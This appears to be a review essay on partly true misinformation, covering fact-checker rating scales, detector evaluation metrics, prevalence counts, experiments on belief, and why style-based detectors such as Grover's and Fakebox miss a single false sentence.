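# Partly true misinformation and why automated detectors miss it

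## What partly true misinformation is and how software judges a text

Partly true misinformation is text in which most statements are correct and one or a few are false in a way that changes what readers conclude. It differs from the popular picture of fake news as pure invention. Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, remarked that fake news is "hardly ever devoid of truth". Research on automatic detection has nevertheless concentrated on invented stories. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, complain that most existing test collections contain predominantly or entirely false stories. High accuracy on such a collection is weak evidence of how a detector would handle an honest-looking article with one wrong fact.

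### Three kinds of text

Researchers have no agreed definition of fake news. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018) defines it broadly as "false news" and adds that a text can be false in whole or in part. This covers both wholly fabricated stories, in which the central event and most of the details are invented, and partly true misinformation, which adds a falsehood to a real event and real details. A true but misleading text contains no false statement but still leads readers to a false conclusion through omission, selection or framing.

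An invented example illustrates the differences. A local newspaper publishes a report on a town's yearly water test, and 19 of its 20 claims are correct. These include the following facts. Inspectors took samples in March from 40 taps, two of them in the primary school. The legal limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre. Six streets still have lead pipes, which the council plans to replace next year. Lead can harm the development of young children. The false claim is that the highest lead reading was above the legal limit, when it was actually 4 micrograms per litre.

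The false reading tells residents that their water failed when it actually passed, so the article's message is the opposite of the truth even though 95% of its claims are correct. The true claims now seem to support the false one. Residents would think that children drank contaminated water from the two school taps, and the pipe replacement, which the council had planned anyway, looks like an admission.

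A wholly fabricated version might describe a chemical spill at a nonexistent treatment plant. To mislead with true statements, the reporter would say that the laboratory found lead in the water, leave out the reading and the limit, and mention the school taps next to the sentence about young children. Zhou and Zafarani class this as cherry-picking, which they describe as "commonly factual" although its purpose is to mislead. Their definition of fake news requires something non-factual, so it excludes a cherry-picked article.

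The kinds overlap more than their definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues, who call partly true articles "mixed-truth", distinguish small alterations of a factual detail (as in the water report), true facts placed in the wrong context, and invented context around a true claim. The more context is invented, the closer the article comes to fabrication. Horák, Baisa and Herman (2021), in *Technological Approaches to Detecting Online Disinformation and Manipulation*, define propaganda as text that reports at least partly true events and frames them for a purpose. That definition covers both the water report and its cherry-picked version.

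### What a detector looks at

A detector can judge the water report as a whole or in smaller parts, and this choice limits what it can report. A whole-article detector returns one score or label for all 20 claims together. A sentence-level detector labels each sentence, but one sentence can contain both true and false claims. A claim is a single statement that evidence could show to be true or false, so "The laboratory tested 40 samples and found lead above the legal limit" contains two claims, one of them wrong.

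Two units, the span and the knowledge element, are smaller or more abstract than the claim. A span is an exact run of words within a sentence. In the water report, the false span is the word "above". A knowledge element is an entity, relation or event extracted from the text, such as who did what to whom. Horák and colleagues describe the common format for storing such facts, a triple of subject, predicate and object. The statement that Paris is the capital of France becomes (Paris, capital of, France). The false element in the water report would be (lead reading, exceeds, legal limit).

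Surveys classify detectors in slightly different ways. Zhou and Zafarani divide them by the evidence they use: the knowledge in the text, its style, its spread and its source. *SARC* (2025), a more recent paper on social media detection, groups them into content, social context and language models. For partly true misinformation, it helps to distinguish four families of detectors.

Style-based detectors judge a text by its wording and style, without checking facts. The software learns from labelled examples which patterns are associated with deception, such as vocabulary, sentence length, emotional tone, the proportion of modal verbs, or any regularities a neural network finds in the raw text. Horák and colleagues explain that this approach assumes writers who know they are deceiving will phrase things differently. When only one word of an honest report has changed, there is little difference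 in phrasing to detect.

A second family of detectors uses signals from sources and sharing patterns. These systems may check a website against lists of trusted and distrusted sites, or trace a message through a social network to determine who started it, how fast it spread and whether anyone refuted it. These signals do not depend on the article's content, and sharing data do not exist until people begin to share the article.

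People now routinely ask language models whether a text or post is true. The model answers from its training, sometimes after written reasoning or a web search. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests to Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, from January and February 2026. These were a 10% sample of the requests that matched their search phrases.

Evidence-based fact-checking comes closest to what a human checker does. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu et al., 2017) calls checking an article's major claims the most straightforward way to detect false news. The system first finds the claims. For a long text, this requires decomposition, which means splitting the text into separate claims that a reader could understand alone. The system then retrieves evidence for each claim and tests for entailment, which means checking whether the evidence,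 if true, makes the claim true. The system in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) goes further and breaks each claim into questions, which it generates and answers one at a time until it has covered the whole claim.

The families overlap in practice. A chatbot with web search combines a language model's judgment with evidence-based checking, in proportions that may vary from one answer to the next.

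### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a test set holds 100 articles, of which 20 are partly true misinformation and 80 are accurate. A detector flags 25 articles, of which 15 are misinformation and 10 are accurate, so it misses five of the 20 misinformation articles.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all articles that the detector judges correctly | (15 + 70) / 100 = 85% |
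| Precision | share of flagged articles that are really false | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Recall | share of false articles that the detector flags | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| False alarm rate | share of true articles that the detector wrongly flags | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. A detector that never flags anything would score 80% on the same test set, with a recall of zero. The problem is worse for individual claims. Software that labels every claim in the water report true is 95% accurate but misses the misinformation it was meant to find.

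Precision has a different weakness, since it depends on the proportion of articles that are misinformation. If the same detector faces 20 false articles among 800 accurate ones, it still catches 15 but now flags 100 accurate articles. Precision drops from 60% to 13%, although recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. A test set that is one-fifth misinformation can therefore make a tool look far more usable than it would be on a news site where misinformation is rare.

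F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. When there are more than two labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate, applies to detectors that return a score instead of a yes or no. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false article gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one (ties count half). If two false articles score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the false article scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen the score that triggers a flag, but without that cutoff an editor can't know how many false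 alarms to expect.

### The scales human fact-checkers use

All these measures depend on someone having already decided which texts are false. In much of the research, a professional fact-checking site makes that decision, and the best-known sites do not use a simple true-or-false rating.

PolitiFact, an American site that rates political claims, has six levels. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, sets them out. A True statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, and a Mostly True one is accurate but needs clarification. Half True means partially accurate, with important details left out or things taken out of context. A Mostly False statement is true in some small part but passes over facts so important that they would change how it comes across. False means inaccurate, and Pants on Fire means inaccurate and ridiculous. Where a statement combines several factual assertions,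 the editors look at the pieces and then rate the whole. (Mostly False was Barely True until 2011, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), and older datasets still carry that name.)

Snopes, which began by debunking urban legends and rumours, has a similar range of ratings, with "mixture" in the middle. *FakeCovid* (2020), a collection of fact-checks about the pandemic, describes a mixture as containing both significant true and significant false elements. According to Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings*, a rating applies to the specific wording of a claim. In the water report, "Lead in the town's water exceeded the legal limit" is false, but "The town tested 40 taps and found lead above the limit" might be rated a mixture, even though it contains the same error.

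Neither scale is a count of true and false statements. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) applies a version of the Snopes labels to tweets. In that version, a claim is mostly true if its primary elements are true and some ancillary details may be wrong, and mostly false in the reverse case. By that rule the water report, with 19 correct claims out of 20, is probably mostly false, because its one wrong claim, the reading, is the primary element. A human checker judges importance almost without noticing, but software needs a source for that judgment.

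The scales also combine error and omission, which should be kept separate here. PolitiFact's Half True covers both statements that are partly inaccurate and statements that leave out important details. In its early years, PolitiFact defined the rating as accurate but lacking important details, so a statement could receive it without containing anything false. The tweet dataset likewise labels tweets that lack significant context as "mixture". A detector trained on these middle labels therefore learns from partly true misinformation and true but misleading text under the same label.

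Penn State, whose researchers compared Snopes and PolitiFact, reports that the two sites gave different ratings to 228 of 749 matching claims, about 30%. The study, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee and colleagues, 2023), found only one real conflict among the 749 after adjusting for minor differences in rating. Wack and Warren found the same pattern when two people sorted 100 of Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84% overall, and on 99% of the answers that both had called either true or false. Nearly all their disagreements were over what counted as mixed.

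This is a fair argument for using two labels, since people can apply them consistently. But researchers must then decide what to do with mixtures of true and false content, and they have made incompatible choices. Potthast and colleagues counted mixtures as fake news. So did Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, because they considered a statement with both true and false elements inaccurate overall. *CAAFC* (2026), which presents an automated fact-checker, counts "misleading" and "partially true" as false so that datasets with different labels can share one scale. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, instead counted Half True as true. Wang and colleagues excluded mixtures from the fact-checked claims they used to build their test articles, to be sure of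 a clear starting point.

Half True claims made up 19.8% of the 17,856 PolitiFact claims that Sahitaj and colleagues used. Counting them as true makes 52.7% of the dataset true, while counting them as false would reduce that share to 32.9%. If a system labelled every half-truth false, its answers on about a fifth of the dataset would be scored as all right or all wrong, depending on the convention.

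Scores also rise when there are fewer labels. The best language model in the same experiment reached an accuracy of 40.5% with five labels, 58.9% with three and 73.4% with two. Much of that rise is due to chance, since random guessing in proportion to how common each label is would have scored 21.3%, 37.1% and 50.1%. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, kept all six PolitiFact levels. Standard models such as GPT-4o, working without outside evidence, had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when choosing between true and false, but on the full scale correctly identified only 10% to 47% of the claims, depending on the level. These models are old by now, but the number of labels would affect the scores of newer ones too.

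Merging labels does little harm at the bottom of the scale. Shukla and colleagues combine False with Pants on Fire, which loses no information about truth because the two differ only in how ridiculous the claim is. Merging labels in the middle of the scale does lose information. Labeling the water report "false" is defensible, but a resident who sees that label cannot tell whether the test took place, whether the pipes are really lead, or which of the 20 claims the newspaper needs to correct.

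## How often fake news is mostly true, and whether that makes it more convincing

To explain why partly true misinformation matters, researchers often claim both that most fake news is of this kind and that readers find it more convincing than complete invention. In *DariMis*, Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, one of the main languages of Afghanistan, and found that partly true content was the largest category. They also call it arguably the most dangerous, because its partial accuracy makes it "more persuasive". They tested no viewers, and support this claim by citing a policy report and a study of reminders to think about accuracy.

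Counting articles can show what circulates, but finding out what people believe takes an experiment with readers. Either claim could hold without the other.

### What the counts measure

Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, come closest to counting partly true articles directly. They collected articles from websites with a low rating for factual reporting and read about 40 that spread false claims. More than 55% of these mixed correct and incorrect information, and all but one or two claims in each mixed article were factual. About a third of the 40 also used propaganda techniques, which often involve emotional language or logical fallacies.

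Forty articles are too few to establish that mixed articles are the majority. Even if Huang and McKeown had drawn them at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. All forty also came from untrustworthy sites, so the sample could not include a generally reliable newspaper that gets one important fact wrong, like the one in the water report. Huang and McKeown read the articles to help them generate realistic training articles for detectors, which is a much less demanding purpose than measuring how common the mixture is.

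*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* covers far more articles. Five BuzzFeed journalists went claim by claim through a week of posts and linked articles that nine political publishers put out shortly before the 2016 US election. Potthast and colleagues recovered 1,627 of the articles. The journalists had rated 87 of these mostly false and 212 a mixture of true and false, so mixtures made up 71% of the articles that failed the check.

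That is weaker support than it seems, because of how the journalists' guidelines defined the labels. They reserved "mixture" for articles with roughly equal amounts of accurate information and false or unsupported information, though they also mentioned accurate stories under a false headline. An article whose central claim was false counted as "mostly false", even if nearly everything else in it was right, so the water report would probably have been one of the 87. Partly true misinformation may therefore appear under both labels, and we can't tell from the totals how much of it there is.

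The choice of publishers also affects the results. All nine had verified Facebook accounts, and three were mainstream outlets, which produced eight of the mixtures and none of the mostly false articles. Including anonymous websites that invent stories for advertising money would probably have raised the share of fabricated articles. But even sites known for fake news may not mainly publish invented stories. News Co/Lab's *Readers don't buy outright lies* (2019) summarises a study of such sites by Rachel Mourão and Craig Robertson, who concluded that partisanship and identity politics define fake news more than deception does. They called it a "genre blend" of news conventions, entertainment and opinion.

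The best-known count is in the Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, which covers 225 items that fact-checkers rated false or misleading between January and March 2020. The researchers classed 38% as completely fabricated and 59% as "reconfigured", meaning that someone had spun, twisted or reworked existing and often true information.

The 59% includes several kinds of content. Images or videos with a wrong description made up 24% of the sample. One post presented a photograph of untouched vegan food on an otherwise empty supermarket shelf as coronavirus panic buying, but the photograph dated from 2017, before a hurricane in Texas. A few other items were edited pictures and clips. The subtype nearest to partly true misinformation, which the researchers call "misleading content", accounted for 29%. One widely shared post of medical advice from somebody's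 uncle sensibly recommended washing hands, but wrongly claimed that 26 or 27 degrees Celsius was hot enough to kill the virus.

On the narrower comparison, fabrication (38%) was more common than mixtures of true and false statements (at most 29%). The subtype behind the 29% figure also covers true details that someone selected or moved into a new context.

*DariMis* has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its annotators labelled 60.0% of the videos partly true, 22.6% misinformation and 17.4% true, so 73% of the flawed videos were partly true. But the partly true label covered accurate elements in a misleading context, selective omission and exaggerated framing, so it included content that was true but misleading. Baktash and colleagues report that true and partly true videos were the hardest to tell apart, since many videos distorted the meaning of verifiable facts without stating anything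 explicitly false. The annotators labelled a video misinformation if its primary claim was false, so the water report would also have received that label.

The 60% figure describes the researchers' sample, not Dari YouTube in general. They gathered videos from news, commentary, health and public affairs channels, and by searching for subjects such as politics, religion, conflict and themes close to conspiracy theories.

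The annotators also rated how much harm each video could do if people believed it. They rated 56% of the misinformation videos as medium or high harm, compared with 22% of the partly true ones. There were many more partly true videos, so the totals were almost equal, at 1,163 misinformation videos and 1,206 partly true ones. But the annotators gave the highest harm rating to 377 misinformation videos and only 70 partly true ones. This is odd because the paper calls partly true videos arguably the most dangerous category, although the ratings reflect the annotators' judgment of potential harm, not actual effects on viewers.

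In all four counts, mixed or reworked items outnumber complete inventions or mostly false ones, and they make up between 55% and 73% of the flawed material. The stronger claim, that most fake news is mostly true, rests on the just over 20 mixed articles that Huang and McKeown found. Lee and Lee (2024) wrote in *Measuring Falseness in News Articles Based on Concealment and Overstatement* that no study had analysed the ratio of true to untrue information to determine when a text becomes false. Their own study does not fill this gap, because they chose only Korean news articles that a fact-checking site had rated plainly false, 43 in all, and compared the nouns in them instead of checking the claims.

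The figures are also uncertain because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. They have limited time and cannot see private messages, and the Reuters Institute's researchers suspect that they miss a large volume of low-grade material made for profit. Including that material would probably lower the measured share of misinformation that contains some truth, while including accurate stories that people share to promote a misleading narrative would raise it. Goel, Green and colleagues call this use of accurate stories "potentially far more prevalent" than the spread of stories from unreliable sites in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*.

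### A competition to write fake news

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, describe a four-week competition at Penn State in spring 2024 in which 110 students, staff and faculty used chatbots to write 252 fake news stories. Participants also had to describe how they made each story and explain why it was fake. The researchers used the descriptions to sort the stories by method.

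In the second phase, 84 other people each read 18 stories and judged whether they were real or fake without using the internet. Nine were fakes from the competition, and nine were real articles from outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN. Three people judged each fake. The detection rates below cover only the stories without pictures.

| How the participant made the story | Share of the 252 stories | Share that readers caught |
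|---|---|---|
| Started from a false statement and had the chatbot expand it | 46.0% | 65.7% |
| Gave a simple instruction about topic or style | 26.6% | 67.8% |
| Had the chatbot imitate existing articles | 17.1% | 60.0% |
| Supplied true facts and had the chatbot distort them | 11.5% | 70.6% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, since a story could involve more than one method.)

Participants wrote only 29 stories by distorting supplied facts, the method closest to partly true misinformation. Four times as many stories began with a false statement. This is evidence against the idea that people who set out to deceive naturally choose a mostly true story.

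It is weak evidence about misinformation in general, however. The participants were volunteers competing for prize money, and expanding a false sentence is about the easiest way to use a chatbot. Someone running a political website has different incentives and often has a real event to write about. The categories also describe what the participant gave the chatbot, not how much of the finished story was true. An article could surround one invented discovery with a lot of correct background about dinosaurs, or start from true facts and distort nearly all of them.

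Readers caught 70.6% of the fact-distorting stories, a higher rate than for any of the other three methods. If mixing in true facts made a story more convincing, they should have caught fewer of these stories.

This is a smaller result than it looks. The percentages imply that readers caught 12 of just 17 stories. Two more misses would have brought the rate down to 59%, the lowest in the table, and with so few stories the underlying rate could be anything from about 47% to 87%. One could also argue that imitating a real article leaves many true details in place, so that both methods produce mixtures. Combining them gives roughly 36 caught out of 57, or 63%, against 86 out of 129, or 67%, for the other two. The difference is far too small to mean anything. The competition gives no support to the claim that mixtures persuade better, but it can't refute it either. (The language models that took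 the same test all did worse than people on the fact-distorting stories, so a mixture may be harder for software even where it is no harder for readers.)

Participants added real facts to five finished fakes, about 2% of cases. Readers caught half of those without pictures, but there were too few for the figure to be useful. Participants also revised some stories by hand, removing unnatural phrases, fake-sounding names and the like from the chatbot's text. Readers caught only 38.5% of these, apparently five out of 13. That group is also tiny, but careful editing was the technique in the competition most likely to have fooled people, if any did.

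All these readers knew that some stories were fake, and they also labelled many real articles fake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the warning. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz found in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that expecting falsehoods weakens the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. Someone scrolling through a news feed gets no warning, and would probably catch fewer fakes of every kind. The warning might also have helped most with the stories that seemed most true, though nobody tested this. If it did, the competition's results understate the advantage of mixing truth with falsehood.

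### Experiments on belief

The idea that half-truths are especially dangerous is much older than research on fake news. The Victorian poet Tennyson wrote that "a lie which is part a truth is a harder matter to fight". Taken literally, this is about refuting a lie, which could be hard even if the lie isn't unusually easy to believe.

The most direct evidence on both points comes from *Degrees of deception* (2023), by Michael Hameleers, Edda Humprecht, Judith Möller and Jula Lühring. They showed 1,490 people in Germany COVID-19 misinformation that varied in how false it was. Some of it concerned immigration, a politically charged subject, and some concerned runners, which was not. Participants found partly false information more credible and persuasive than completely false information, and it was harder to correct. They also tended to believe misinformation that agreed with what they already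 thought. Fact-checks made the misinformation less credible on both subjects but did not change attitudes toward migrants.

This large experiment is the best support for the claim about persuasion, but it is unclear why the partially false version did better. A completely false story usually has to make a more far-fetched claim, so readers may have been responding to the plausibility of the falsehood rather than to the true statements around it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could put the same false statement into two texts. In the water report example, one group would see the false reading for lead among 19 correct claims, and another would see it among 19 false ones. Both groups would then say whether they believed the reading.

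Barchetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, partly address this by keeping the statements the same and changing their order. They first had 383 students rate the truth of 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified crops. They then picked true statements that the students recognised as true and false ones that they recognised as false, with no significant difference between liberals and conservatives. They joined pairs of these statements with "therefore" to make invented social media posts. One post went from the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses to the false conclusion that sustainability means choosing the environment over people.

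In the first experiment, 287 people rated how truthful and honest a post was. Posts that opened with a true statement scored higher than posts that opened with a false one. Whether the second statement was true made no significant difference. A true statement followed by a false one scored about as high as two true statements, and a false statement followed by a true one scored about as low as two false ones.

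Combining a true statement with a false one made a post more believable only when the true statement came first. A writer who opens with facts and slips in a falsehood later could benefit from this, but the result doesn't show that mixtures are persuasive in general. In a second experiment, with 425 people and statements about genetically modified crops, the effect appeared only among participants who scored low on a test of how profound they find meaningless sentences. Those with middling or high scores rated all the posts as about equally true.

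A more serious problem with applying these results to news is that participants rated the post as a whole, so a good score for a true-then-false post does not show that they believed the false half. Many probably knew it was wrong, since Barchetti and colleagues had deliberately chosen falsehoods that people recognise. Partly true misinformation instead contains falsehoods that readers cannot recognise, such as the false lead reading in the water report. The experiments also give little support to Tennyson's point about refutation. In the first experiment, when participants saw the post again with a rebuttal, ratings fell by about the same amount for every combination, although posts with a true opening were still rated higher.

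In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein used material that looks more like a news story. They arranged true and false statements into coherent narratives and distracted half of their participants. People misremembered explicitly false statements as true, and the false statements influenced the judgments of distracted and undistracted participants alike. This shows that people can absorb falsehoods from a partly true narrative, but not whether they would absorb fewer from one that was entirely false.

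Another theory is that a false claim is more believable when part of it is familiar, a "kernel of truth". In *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, McLennan (2023) tested this in three experiments with trivia. For instance, participants might read that the Nile flows northwards, then later judge whether the Nile is the longest river in Asia. If familiarity with half of a claim makes it more convincing, they should call such claims true more often than completely new ones.

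In the first experiment, with 292 people, half-familiar claims were no more convincing than new ones, and one version did slightly worse. Exact repetition raised the share of claims that participants called true by 25 percentage points, which is the usual illusory truth effect. McLennan suspected that participants could still remember the original claims after ten minutes and notice the mismatch, so the second experiment left a gap of almost three days. The result was the same. A third experiment, which varied the claims that participants saw alongside the half-familiar ones, also found no benefit. A reader who recognises the name of the town is therefore unlikely to believe the false lead reading for that reason alone. McLennan did not test whether surrounding a false claim with true sentences that support it makes it more convincing.

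Given this evidence, the confident claims in detection research look premature. Huang and McKeown write that the correct information makes the few false claims "even more believable", and Lee and Lee say partly false articles are harder to identify than completely fabricated ones. Lee and Lee tested no readers, but Huang and McKeown asked crowd workers to rate the plausibility of 100 of their own articles, in which a program had replaced one important sentence of a real news story and sometimes added propaganda. For comparison, the workers also rated 100 articles written entirely by an older program.

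The mostly true articles scored 2.25 out of 3 for plausibility, and the fully generated ones scored 2.15. The difference is small, given that professional journalists had written most of the text in the first group and a program had written all of it in the second. The propaganda may also account for some of the difference. Among workers who found an article highly plausible, 29% thought the propaganda had strongly affected their answer.

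The gap between reconfigured and fabricated items looks much larger in engagement. In the Reuters Institute's sample, reconfigured items received 87% of all social media interactions and fabricated ones only 12%. But the researchers had engagement data for just 145 items. Misinformation from politicians, celebrities and other public figures made up 20% of the sample but drew 69% of the engagement, so the gap may exist partly because famous people prefer reworking facts to inventing them. The factsheet calls the difference in engagement statistically significant, but its reported test result (t = 1.241 with 137 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.22, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because people share things for other reasons, including to mock them.

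One large experiment found that people believe partially false stories more readily than completely false ones. None of the work discussed here shows that accurate sentences make readers more likely to believe a particular false sentence among them. That idea is plausible, but intuitions about persuasion may be wrong. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record truthful and false video messages about news events. The speakers expected to be more persuasive when they told the truth, but they weren't.

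## Why detectors that read writing style miss a single falsehood

Style-based detectors have great difficulty with mostly true articles, partly because the accurate sentences outnumber the false one and dominate any score for the text as a whole. A false sentence can also read exactly like a true one, which leaves nothing in the wording to detect. This second problem is more serious, because software can partly overcome the first.

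Writing style can give some clues that news is fake. *Authentic Language in Fake News*, an essay from the US Social Science Research Council, describes a collection of about 3,000 articles in which the fake ones tended to be shorter, with more adverbs, more negative vocabulary and more references to death, sex and anxiety. The factual articles had more apostrophes, perhaps because journalists now write informally and use "don't" rather than "do not". But these are only tendencies, and some invented stories read like ordinary news. One reported that a great white shark had bitten off the arm of an activist who tried to hug it, and gave the man's name, age and home town as a newspaper would. Snopes identified it as fake from the website that published it and from the photograph, which had also appeared in a report about an alligator attack.

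Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation with machine learning. Every method for whole articles relied on proxies, features that tend to accompany misinformation, such as strongly emotional wording or a clickbait headline. Many of these papers report accuracies well above 80%. Only one of them tested its detector against deliberate evasion, and the detector's accuracy dropped from over 80% to about 50%.

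Writing style may also track something other than truth. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, style separated hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but fake news from real news poorly (F1 of 0.46). *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites this contrast as a sign that a distinctive style does not reliably indicate falsehood.

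### How true sentences dilute a false one

A simple detector could give every sentence a suspicion score and average the scores over the article. Suppose the scores of true sentences have a standard deviation of σ, and false sentences score δ higher on average. The article has n sentences, of which k are false.

The false sentences add kδ to the total, so they raise the average by kδ/n. The average also varies by chance from one article to the next, though less than single sentences do, because high and low scores partly cancel. If the sentence scores are independent, the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. How well the detector can tell false articles from true ones depends on the size of the shift relative to this chance variation:

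separation = (kδ/n) ÷ (σ/√n) = kδ / (σ√n)

If half the articles are false and each group's scores are normally distributed, the best cutoff is halfway between the two groups' averages. The detector is then right with probability Φ(separation/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The results below are for 20 sentences and δ = 2σ.

| False sentences out of 20 | Separation | Best possible accuracy |
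|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 87% |
| 20 | 8.94 | almost 100% |

A shift of 2σ is generous to the detector, which would be right 84% of the time if it judged sentences one at a time and half of them were false. With 19 true sentences around the false one, accuracy falls to 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. At the best cutoff, the detector would catch 59% of the false articles but also flag 41% of the accurate ones. So a detector that is fairly good at recognising a false sentence can be nearly perfect on wholly fabricated stories and still be nearly useless on something like the water report.

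A single false sentence is harder to detect in a longer article. With one false sentence among 80, the best accuracy is 54%. An article four times as long needs twice as many false sentences to be as easy to catch.

The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they are accurate only if sentence scores are independent. Sentences by the same writer tend to resemble each other, and an honest journalist with a lively style may get high suspicion scores throughout an article. If the scores within an article had a correlation of just 0.1, the best accuracy would fall to 55% for one false sentence and 74% for five, though an article with 20 false sentences would still be easy to catch.

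Adding the scores instead of averaging them makes no difference, since this multiplies both the shift and the chance variation by n. Averaging the verdicts on separate claims has much the same weakness. A detector that judged an article by its most suspicious sentence would do better, reaching about 66% for one false sentence in 20, but not by much, because some harmless sentence among the 20 will often look odd.

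The choice between averaging and using the most suspicious sentence matters far more when the falsehood has a strong mark. With δ = 4σ, averaging gives 67% and the most suspicious sentence gives 92%. Better design or training can therefore reduce dilution if δ is large.

### A false sentence with no mark

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when δ is large and when it is not. They used the detector that comes with Grover, a language model trained on news. This detector was then the state of the art in judging text by style. Before most tests they fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of the kind of article it would have to catch.

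In one set of tests, the detector had to recognise machine-written text. Before fine-tuning, it caught 98% of texts that another language model had written in full. When a model had continued a *New York Times* article, so that a fifth of the text was machine-written, the detector caught 20%. When the model had added a single sentence, it caught 1%. These results illustrate dilution, although the fully machine-written texts came from a different collection.

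Fine-tuning almost entirely removed the problem. In another set of tests, the detector had to recognise falsehood, and fine-tuning helped much less.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles from fully machine-written ones | 94% |
| Human-written articles from ones with a fifth machine-written | 95% |
| Human-written articles from ones with a single machine-written sentence | 95% |
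| Original articles from ones with two inverted statements | 53% |
| Original articles from ones with six inverted statements | 65% |
| Original articles from ones with ten inverted statements | 65% |

Inverting a statement means reversing its meaning by adding or removing a word such as "not". Schuster and colleagues kept the number of negations in each article the same, so that counting them would not reveal the change.

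A single machine-written sentence was much easier to find than ten inverted statements, so dilution is not the whole explanation. The machine-written sentence was easier to find because it had a style of its own, though always coming at the end of the article may also have helped. An inverted statement keeps the journalist's vocabulary and rhythm, so its δ is close to zero.

The formula gives a rough idea of how close. An accuracy of 53% corresponds to a separation of about 0.15, or 0.075 for each of the two inverted statements, compared with 0.45 for a false sentence in the worked example. At that rate, ten inverted statements should give an accuracy of about 65%, which matches the experiment, and six should give about 59%, which is somewhat lower than the experimental result. Grover's detector does not simply average sentence scores, so the match for ten may be luck.

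In a further test, Grover wrote both the true and the false text. It answered questions about CNN articles, each answer became an extra sentence in the article, and annotators labeled the answers true or false. The fine-tuned detector distinguished machine-written answers from human-written ones with 83% accuracy, but it distinguished true machine-written answers from false ones with only 71% accuracy.

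Even the 71% accuracy probably overstates how well the detector could identify false answers by their style. The annotators labeled an answer false if any part of it was wrong, so false answers tended to be longer, and a program that used only length scored 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

Schuster and colleagues also gave about 100 of these examples to two volunteers. The one who had only the text reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could look things up, reached 0.84. Two people are too few to estimate how much looking things up helps, but the result fits the rest of the experiment. The missing information was outside the article, and neither a person nor a program could recover it from the wording.

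People did better than the detector on articles with two inverted statements, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.53, perhaps because they know things about the world that make some inversions sound absurd. The researchers also helped them by highlighting the negations, but they still recognised only 59% of the altered articles. The researchers found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the articles people missed, so some of the "false" articles may not have been false.

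People may phrase things differently when they lie, but a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style. A detector also cannot treat all machine-written text as suspect, because honest writers use the same models to draft and edit.

### Changing the facts and keeping the words

Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, ran a less formal test on Fakebox, a detector with a reported accuracy above 95%. Fakebox scored an article's text from 0 to 1 according to how much it resembled real news. It labelled texts above 0.6 "impartial" and those below 0.4 "biased", and treated the rest as uncertain.

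The detector did badly even before anyone tampered with the articles. On 6,335 articles, half real and half fake, it gave no clear verdict on 15% and classified 62% of the rest correctly. Of the real articles that got a verdict, it labeled 56% biased. Many of these were amateurish in style or contained words such as "terror", "prison" and "Trump".

The researchers then took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and altered them by hand in three ways.

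Researchers changed the facts in an article about Walmart and the Republican Party by replacing every "Walmart" with "Apple", which made the whole story about the wrong company. The score fell by 0.0073.

Zhou and colleagues swapped subject and object, so that a gangster shot a policeman instead of the other way round. The detector's score did not change, which they attribute to the word frequencies staying the same.

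They also tested invented causes, by which they mean false links between unrelated events. They merged a real article about Walmart, which scored 0.7151, with one about local politics in Cleveland, which scored 0.7652. The combined article scored 0.8585, higher than either. An average would have fallen between the two scores, so Fakebox seems to have done something closer to adding up evidence of professional writing. The test is weaker than its name suggests, because putting two stories in one article does not necessarily assert that one caused the other.

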